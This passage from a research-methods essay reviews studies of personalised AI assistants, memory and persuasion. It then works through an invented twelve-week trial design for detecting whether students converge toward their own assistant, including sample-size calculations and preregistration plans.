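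Viranda and colleagues swapped the information only when they scored the replies. No one talked to an ARC that had another person's profile, so the study can't show how a swap would affect users. It does show that, before running a swapped-context trial, researchers should check how much better an assistant's replies fit the user's profile than a stranger's. If the replies fit both almost equally well, the two groups will receive nearly the same treatment, and a null result will mean very little.

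The .08 could overstate or understate how much ARC used its profiles. A person with bad knees will probably mention them in a session on exercise, and any assistant would then talk about knees, with or without a profile. On the other hand, everyone filled in the same questionnaires, so their profiles probably shared much of the same wording, and embeddings may have missed personal details that a human reader would notice. Giving some participants an ARC with no profile would at least have shown how much came from the conversation.

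Users' impressions can't replace this check. ARC's users gave it average ratings of 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5 for adapting to their health, abilities and preferences. In the marketing experiment by Kelley and colleagues, 72% of people with the generic assistant felt it was tailored to them, compared with about 90% of those with a personalised one. But when the researchers compared the replies with each person's profile, they found signs of personalisation in only 7.6% of the generic assistant's replies and 34% of the fully personalised assistant's.

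### What changes with repeated use, and what memory adds

In the Google DeepMind study, most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People talked with their assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day about a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how they show affection. Their sense of closeness to it rose by .15 points per session, or .6 points from the first session to the fifth. The groups' averages differed by at most .06. Whichever version they had, people also found the assistant more competent and useful over time and described their conversations as deeper.

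Participants whose assistant had memory or survey information rated it as clearly more personalised than the control group rated theirs, by .67 and .79 standard deviations respectively, so the assistants differed enough for people to notice. The survey group also became less reluctant to take its assistant's advice, and its gap below the control group shrank from .39 points to about .19 by the last day.

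Akbulut and colleagues plausibly attribute the general changes to repeated exposure, but they randomised only the type of assistant, not the number of sessions. The changes could also have come from the different topics each day, or from people becoming more comfortable with the researchers and the questionnaires. A randomly chosen group that talked with the assistant only on the first and last days would help separate these explanations.

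Memory itself may have had two effects. The number of personal details people mentioned rose by about .16 per session in the control group and .25 in the memory group. In a task at the end of the study, the assistant suggested alternative uses for a household object. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more than the control group when the suggestions were plausible (*p* = .027), but no more of the impossible ones. These analyses were exploratory and did not correct for the study's many comparisons, so one or both results could be due to chance.

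The researchers measured closeness, reliance, disclosure and attitudes to advice, none of which is convergence. A person can feel close to an assistant without changing how they write or judge. Extra disclosure could increase similarity without changing the person, because an assistant with memory would have more of their words and opinions to reuse. The 4,960 conversations would suit a first look at convergence, but a proper test would also need people's unaided work from before and after.

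The study could also have missed small effects. With about 330 people per group, a single measure at the end has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations. An effect specific to each person-AI pair might well be smaller.

Kirk and colleagues followed about three times as many people per group for four weeks. UK adults talked with Llama-3.1-70B, now an old model, for five to ten minutes every weekday. For 999 of them, the assistant had summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them. For 997, it had no such memory. Personalisation had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the assistant, or on their emotional and social health.

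Memory did lead people to see the assistant as slightly more like a friend, and to rate AI as seeming more conscious by 4.5 points out of 100. But people's beliefs about their AI could change without their language or other opinions changing.

About half of the participants discussed UK policies with an assistant that argued for each proposal. They rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after every conversation, so it would be possible to test whether memory increases the shift toward the assistant's position. But the results Kirk and colleagues report for political conversations are about how people experienced them. For instance, people found them 4.3 points more helpful than emotional conversations. The paper doesn't report whether memory changed people's political opinions, and the researchers leave their experiments on moral persuasion and charitable giving to a separate paper.

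Every assistant argued for the proposal, so even a clear effect on political opinion would have been hard to call specific to a particular person and their assistant. Scoring the reasons people gave would be more informative, because an assistant with memory could have developed different arguments with different users.

### When only the AI's output changes

AI agents can also choose things for people. A personalised agent's choices may resemble its user's, but this doesn't mean the user has changed. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared generic and personalised agents in two studies. In the first, for each of 1,000 people, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages the person already followed. The personalised agent was given the person's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their personality and interests based on their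 status updates. The baseline was a random choice from each pair.

In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts. Two agents using a newer model, GPT-5-mini, chose from the same lists. One was generic, and the other had a summary based on the person's ChatGPT history.

The researchers measured how varied the choices were and how distinctive, meaning how far they avoided popular items. Topical diversity is how evenly the choices are spread over categories. In the first study, psychological diversity is how much the pages differ in their followers' personalities. In the second, it is how much the items differ in meaning. The table shows differences from the baseline in standard deviations.

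| Measure | Study 1: generic | Study 1: personalised | Study 2: generic | Study 2: personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −.21 | −.08 | −2.20 | +.74 |
| Topical diversity | −.21 | −.31 | +.29 | No reliable difference |
| Psychological diversity | +.12 | −.09 | +.29 | −.18 |

The generic agents consistently chose more popular items. Personalisation reduced this effect in the first study and reversed it in the second, where the personalised agent's choices were more unusual than people's own. But in both studies the personalised agent covered a narrower range than the generic one. People with personalised agents could therefore end up with lists that differ from each other but are each less varied than a generic agent's.

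These differences are in what the agents chose, not in what people liked afterwards. A researcher who judged someone's taste by a watchlist that an agent had filled would find that it closely matched the agent's choices, even if the person had never looked at the list. The co-written essays on social media had the same problem, since the AI wrote some of the text.

Matz and colleagues did randomise the order in which people saw the items, which could have affected their own choices. The order was set by a generic version of ChatGPT, a personalised version, or chance. The only significant difference was that choices differed slightly in distinctiveness between the personalised and random orders. The intervention was mild, because everyone could still see all 150 items and made their choices in a single session. The result gives little reason to think the large differences between the agents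 would carry over to people's own preferences.

Kelley and colleagues also found a large change in the AI's replies. Everyone completed questionnaires, creativity tests and an interview about work style, so all the groups had done the same preparation. The researchers then gave 116 people a generic assistant, 114 a fully personalised one and 101 a partially personalised one. Late in the conversations, the generic assistant's replies were 41% closer to the personalised assistant's starting point than to their own.

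Kelley and colleagues attribute this to the personalised assistant having a profile of the user from the beginning, while the generic one needed several exchanges to adapt. This may be partly right, but the generic assistant also asked more questions about strategy, and the personalised one did more of the requested work. If every conversation moves from planning to drafting and the personalised assistant starts drafting sooner, the generic assistant will seem to catch up even without learning anything about the user.

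The two assistants' replies also drifted in different directions as the conversations went on. The 41% describes only the AI's replies, so it can't show whether the users' writing moved toward either assistant.

The result still matters for designing a trial, because a generic assistant becomes less generic during a conversation as it receives more of the user's writing. Personalisation in the personalised group was also concentrated in roughly the first three exchanges and then declined, so the contrast between the groups may be greatest at the start. Several short sessions, each beginning without the previous transcript, would preserve that contrast better than one long conversation.

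The finished campaigns offer a rough check on whether personalised assistants pulled people in different directions. If they did, campaigns written with them should be more varied than those written with the generic assistant. Kelley and colleagues scored each campaign by how far it differed from the average campaign. The mean score was 53.7 with the generic assistant and 52.3 with the fully personalised one, a difference well within the margin of error.

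Among campaigns in the top third for quality, those from the personalised group were more unusual by 20.5 points. But personalisation also raised quality by .59 points, on a scale where campaigns written by AI alone scored 8 out of 10, so the best campaigns in the two groups may have come from different kinds of people. Participants also had the assistant available while writing their campaigns, so the greater variety could reflect differences in the AI's text rather than in their own writing.

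### Why persuasion is a different test

Results from persuasion experiments seem to conflict on whether using personal information makes arguments more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested several ways of adapting political arguments to a person's demographic data or initial attitudes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, these adaptations had small effects compared with those of the model's size, its further training and the rhetorical strategies researchers told it to use.

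In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Eder and colleagues report that GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had sociodemographic information about its opponent. With this information, it was 81.7% more likely than a human debater to increase the opponent's agreement.

This figure includes both GPT-4's advantage over a human and the advantage of having personal information. If GPT-4 without the information already had a 50% higher chance than a human, personalisation would have raised its chance by only about 21% (1.817/1.5). Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalisation with other ways of making an AI more persuasive, so the two sets of results may be closer than they first appear. The studies also differed in the kind of personal information and the format of the conversation.

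Even if personalisation made an assistant much more persuasive, this wouldn't be evidence of dyad-specific convergence. Suppose two students rate their support for higher water prices at 40 and 60 out of 100, and every assistant in the study argues for 80. If generic assistants would move the students to 45 and 65, and personalised ones would move them to 55 and 75, personalisation triples the shift from 5 points to 15. But each student is still as close to the other student's assistant as to their own, since both assistants argued for 80, so the within-versus-between gap on this measure is zero.

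Randomly assigning assistants to argue for 80 or for 20 would create a gap, but that gap might not be specific to each student and their assistant. As in the co-writing experiments, assistants arguing for the same side could be interchangeable, so a fair test would compare a student whose assistant argued for 80 with other assistants that also argued for 80.

A persuasive assistant can make its user less similar to it. For example, if an assistant that uses a lot of semicolons persuades a student to avoid them, the student's style moves away from the assistant's.

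People's ratings of an assistant's persuasiveness are even less informative. Participants in the experiment by Eder and colleagues found the AI more persuasive when it already agreed with them, which left less disagreement to resolve. A personalised assistant that adopted the student's opinion on the first day could match it perfectly for three months without changing the student's mind.

To test for dyad-specific convergence, a researcher could have all the assistants argue for the same policy but give different reasons depending on the student's profile. One might stress fairness to future residents and another the cost of repairs. Some weeks later, each student would rank a list of reasons without using AI. It would be good evidence of dyad-specific convergence if the student's ranking had moved closer to their own assistant's than to those of other assistants supporting the policy, and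 had moved further than the rankings of similar students who used a generic assistant. Giving some students an assistant that uses a stranger's profile would show whether convergence still happens when the reasons don't come from the student's own information.

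## A complete test worked through with numbers

One experiment can combine most of the controls described so far. Suppose 1,600 students, in four groups of 400, write an essay every week for twelve weeks. The students and their results are invented.

The study closest to this design is much smaller. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The first and third dilemmas involved no AI. After the conversation, people's advice shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with the messages another participant got from the same model about the same dilemma. The difference was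 five to seven percentage points. But some of the shared words may have come from the participants, since the chatbots were replying to what they typed.

### Setting up the groups and the targets

Before the study, every student completes a survey about their opinions and hands in some old essays. The researcher turns these into a profile of the student's views and style, without biographical facts. After a first writing test, a lottery decides who gets which assistant:

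- In the own-context group, the assistant has the student's own profile and summaries of their earlier sessions.
- In the swapped-context group, it has the profile and session summaries of a student in the own-context group.
- In the generic group, it has neither.
- The fourth group writes the same weekly essays without an assistant.

Everyone writes without AI before the first session, just after the last one and again two weeks later. The three test topics never come up in the weekly sessions. Rahman and colleagues disabled pasting and rotated their dilemmas so that each appeared about equally often at each stage. The same rotation here keeps the effect of an easy or unusual topic from looking like a change over time.

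Before the first session, each of the 400 personalised assistants must write five essays on every test topic. These essays are the frozen targets, and no student ever sees them. The researcher scores all the students' tests against them, including tests by students who never had an assistant. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used a simple version of this method, scoring every answer to a task against one fixed AI text, whether or not the writer had seen it. The scores of writers who hadn't seen the text show how similar answers are to it without exposure.

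### Dividing up the increase

These are the average similarity scores before the first session and just after the last:

| Group | Own assistant, before | Own assistant, after | Other users' assistants, before | Other users' assistants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-context | .50 | .58 | .42 | .47 |
| Swapped-context | .42 | .48 | .42 | .47 |
| Generic | – | – | .42 | .47 |
| No assistant | – | – | .42 | .44 |

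Students in the own-context group start out closer to their own assistant because it has their profile. The final essays alone show a gap of .58 − .47 = .11, but .08 of that was there before anyone had used an assistant.

The increase of .08 in similarity to their own assistant divides into the same three parts as before:

- Shared drift is .44 − .42 = .02.
- General movement toward the model is (.47 − .42) − .02 = .03.
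- Dyad-specific convergence is (.58 − .50) − (.47 − .42) = .03.

The generic group moved toward other users' assistants as much as the personalised groups did, so in this test that movement didn't depend on having a profile.

Students in the swapped-context group moved .06 toward their own assistant and .05 toward the others, a difference of .01. They apparently picked up a little of their assistant's style even though it came from a stranger's profile. The difference in the own-context group was .03, and the extra .02 seems to depend on the profile being the student's own.

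That .02 could have another explanation. Suppose a student's old essays show them trying to write shorter sentences. An assistant with this profile might write short sentences from the first day, and by the twelfth week the student might be writing them too, having moved toward the frozen target without the assistant's help. Chance can have the same effect, because a student whose first test happened to be unlike their usual writing will probably be closer to their profile in the next one.

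The researcher can check for this in the generic group by building an assistant from each student's profile and collecting its essays, without ever letting the student use it. Suppose students' similarity to these unused assistants rises from .50 to .55. The group also moved .05 toward other students' assistants, so students don't drift toward their own profiles unaided. If similarity had risen to .57 instead, .02 of the own-context group's .03 would probably have happened without the assistant.

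### When the assistant follows the student

Scoring the essays against a target frozen on the first day leaves out the history the student and assistant later share. Scoring them against the assistant from week twelve would include that history, but an assistant that had only adapted to its student would then appear to have influenced the student, as with the semicolons.

Suppose a student and their assistant both open 10% of their paragraphs with a historical example. The student then takes a history course and by week twelve opens 50% of paragraphs this way. The assistant has stored the student's essays and now does the same, but it has not influenced the student. Let similarity be 1 minus the difference between the two rates. The student's similarity to the final assistant rises from 1 − .40 = .60 to 1.00, which looks like strong convergence, while their similarity to the first-day assistant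 falls from 1.00 to .60.

The remedy is to give each assistant a trait that can't have come from its user. Before the first session, the researcher uses a second lottery to assign each assistant a preferred kind of argument: statistics, historical precedent, analogy or the story of one affected person. The researcher instructs the assistant to keep to it whatever its memory contains. A swapped-context assistant gets the same preference as the assistant whose profile it shares. The researcher then tests whether students use their own assistant's kind of argument more often in their unaided essays.

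The student who took the history course had only a one in four chance of getting an assistant that prefers precedent. Students who come to prefer precedent on their own are spread across all four kinds of assistant, so they can't produce an average effect.

Shared drift also cancels out. Suppose raters who don't know which group each student is in sort every argument into one of the four kinds, and each kind starts at 25% of the arguments. Statistics then become fashionable and rise to 40% among all students, while the other kinds fall to 20% each. A quarter of the students have an assistant that prefers statistics, so the average share of arguments that match the assistant's preference is still (40 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4 = 25%.

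The invented results show an increase in all three groups with an assistant. The lottery also assigns a kind of argument to students without an assistant, but only nominally.

| Group | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-context | 25% | 33% | 29% |
| Swapped-context | 25% | 31% | 28% |
| Generic | 25% | 31% | 28% |
| No assistant | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Here the assistants did lead. But the generic ones produced most of the effect, and presumably any assistant with the same preference would have done so. Only the extra two percentage points in the own-context group could come from personal information. The comparison assistants in the similarity scores all had the same preference as the student's own assistant, so this trait doesn't contribute to the .03 either.

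Yakura and colleagues already did this with single words in a picture game. During the game, players used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%, and only 15 of the 496 players noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. We would learn more about how people reason by testing a preferred kind of argument, but that preference is probably harder to pass on.

The trait should be something people use sometimes but not always. A student who already argues from statistics nine times out of ten has almost no room to move toward an assistant that prefers statistics. In older experiments that Wu and Cai review, a partner called a picture by either the more common or the less common of its two names, and the researchers checked which name the participant used later.

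The researcher also has to check that the assistants show their assigned traits. Eder and colleagues ran 50 simulated conversations with their assistants through another model, which identified the assigned opinion in all 50 and the assigned personality in 47. A twelve-week study should repeat the check every few weeks, because stored essays may weaken the trait.

Changing one trait in an assistant can also change others. When Eder and colleagues made assistants more extroverted, the assistants also became more agreeable and conscientious. Likewise, an assistant that prefers statistics might write more formally. If its users also became more formal, the lottery would show that the assistant caused the change, but not that the statistics did.

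### What is left after two weeks

In the final test, the own-context group's similarity is .55 to their own assistants and .46 to other users'. Students without an assistant are still at .44. The same subtractions give these parts:

| | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drift | .02 | .02 |
| General movement toward the model | .03 | .02 |
| Dyad-specific convergence | .03 | .01 |

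If these averages are accurate, anchoring can't explain the last .01 of the dyad-specific convergence, because the students hadn't seen any text from their assistant for two weeks and had never seen it write on the test topics.

The .02 that disappeared could be anchoring, which fades, but it could also be a real habit that faded once students stopped practising it, or phrases they use only with the assistant. Letting them use the assistant again would show whether those phrases come back.

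The remaining .01 might be only a few remembered phrases, and it could still disappear later.

The first test without AI should come immediately after the last session, because some effects fade within minutes and a later test would miss them. Rahman and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot made people give more weight to personal interests, such as success, than reading the fixed text did. The difference was .31 to .43 points on a six-point scale but was close to zero by the end of the next task, which took about six minutes.

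Students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* wrote again without AI a week after some of them had used it. The essays by those who had used AI showed no remaining traces of it and were no more alike than the control group's. This gives some reason to expect small effects after two weeks, although an AI-text detector could easily miss a difference of .01.

### How many students the study needs

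*Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) gives a rule of thumb for comparing two groups. A study needs about 16/*d*² people in each group, where *d* is the difference between the group means in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual .05 level.

The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference, which is √(2/*n*) with *n* people per group. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80%). Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives 15.7/*d*², which rounds to 16/*d*². For *d* = 0.2, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact answer of 394 per group, so the rule's 400 is close enough for planning.

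| Difference (*d*) | Students per group at the end | To recruit if 10% drop out | To recruit if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 178 | 198 | 255 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 445 | 572 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 1,778 | 2,286 |

Suppose the extra movement toward one's own assistant has a standard deviation of .10 across students. Just after the last session, it averages .03 in the own-context group and .01 in the swapped-context group. The difference of .02 is *d* = 0.2, which 400 students per group are enough to detect. After two weeks, the averages are .01 and zero. The difference of .01 is *d* = 0.1, and detecting it takes 1,600 students per group, or 6,400 in all.

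With only 400 per group, the 95% confidence interval for that last difference would run from about −.004 to .024. That range includes both zero and the .02 difference from just after the last session, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the advantage of a student's own profile had disappeared or lasted in full.

An expected *d* of 0.1 or 0.2 isn't especially pessimistic. According to Naqvi and colleagues, the difference between two active teaching methods in health education studies is often only 0.1 to 0.3. The own-context and swapped-context groups also both receive active treatments, and Blevins measured only slight adaptation in ChatGPT's users.

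Naqvi and colleagues advise against using a small pilot to guess the size of the effect, because a pilot that overestimates it by chance would make the main study too small. A pilot is more useful for estimating how much scores vary and how many people drop out. The researcher should set *d* to the smallest difference that would matter.

Measuring the same people twice can reduce the number of students needed. If *r* is the correlation between a person's earlier and later scores, the variance of the change is 2(1 − *r*) times the variance of a single score. With *r* = .7 this is .6, so 240 students per group could detect the same difference as 400 tested only once. With *r* = .3 it is 1.4, so using changes would require more students than testing once. Essays vary a lot from week to week, so averaging two or three per test would make the scores more reliable. The .10 in the example is already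 the standard deviation of a change, so a sample size calculated from it already includes any saving.

Other features of the design increase the required sample size. A researcher who makes three main comparisons and divides the .05 level among them needs about 21/*d*² per group, or about 520 at *d* = 0.2. Assigning assistants by class, to limit spillover between students, also increases it. Naqvi and colleagues' formula multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the class size and ICC is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 20 and an ICC of .05, the factor is 1.95, so 400 becomes 780.

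### Dropout and outside help

In the Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues lost 9.75% of participants between the first session and the fifth, only four days later. A twelve-week study will probably lose more. Another 152 eligible people filled in the intake survey but never started, which is a good reason to hold the lottery after the first writing test.

Dropout is a bigger problem if it differs between groups. Students whose assistant has a stranger's profile might find it irritating and leave, and those who stayed would be the ones it happened to suit. The swapped-context group would then look more like the own-context group than it should. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their groups, but they analysed only people who had completed every session. It would be better to invite all students to the later writing tests, including those who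 have stopped using their assistant, and to analyse them in the groups they were assigned to by lottery.

Some students will use other AI tools. Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of their 54 participants for doing so, although the instructions had forbidden it. But excluding people after the lottery can bring self-selection back. Supervising the writing tests would prevent this outside use where it matters most. For the twelve weeks in between, the researcher can ask students about outside use and check whether the results hold after adjusting for it, as Akbulut and colleagues did.

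### Deciding in advance

There are many ways to score similarity, and a researcher who tried ten of them would have a good chance of finding convergence in at least one. A preregistration for this study should therefore include:

- the main similarity measure and the comparisons that count as primary
- the frozen targets, stored where nobody can change them
- the results of both lotteries, which the raters must not see
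- the model version, and what happens if the company withdraws it
- the smallest difference that would matter, and the sample size that follows from it
- the rules for excluding people or essays.

Plans can still change for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues planned a separate analysis for each kind of adviser people might turn to, but instead used a single model to compare the kinds of adviser directly. They reported and explained the change, so readers can judge it.

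The researcher should also write down beforehand what each result would allow them to conclude:

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users move equally toward all assistants | Shared drift is enough to explain the change | Whether AI text that everyone reads caused the drift |
| Users move further than non-users, but equally toward their own and other users' assistants | Using the model changed how people write | Whether another company's model would have done the same |
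| Own-context students move further toward their own assistant than toward others, and swapped-context students do so just as much | Students pick up their own assistant's style, whoever's profile it has | Whether personal information has a smaller effect than the study could detect |
| The extra movement is larger in the own-context group, and the generic group doesn't move toward its unused assistants | Personal information that fits the student increases convergence | Whether the profile or the shared sessions matter more |
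| Similarity rises against the final assistant but not the frozen target, and students don't acquire the random trait | There is no good evidence that the assistant led | Whether it passed on something that developed during the sessions |
| Students acquire their assistant's random trait | The assistant influenced its user in this respect | Whether it influenced anything else |
| An effect just after the last session is clearly smaller two weeks later | Part of the influence was short-lived | Whether it was anchoring, forgetting or a way of writing kept for the assistant |
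| An effect is still clearly above zero after two weeks, on new topics | Recently seen text can't explain all of it | Whether thinking changed, and how long the effect lasts |
| The confidence interval includes both zero and differences that would matter | The study is inconclusive | Whether there is an effect at all |
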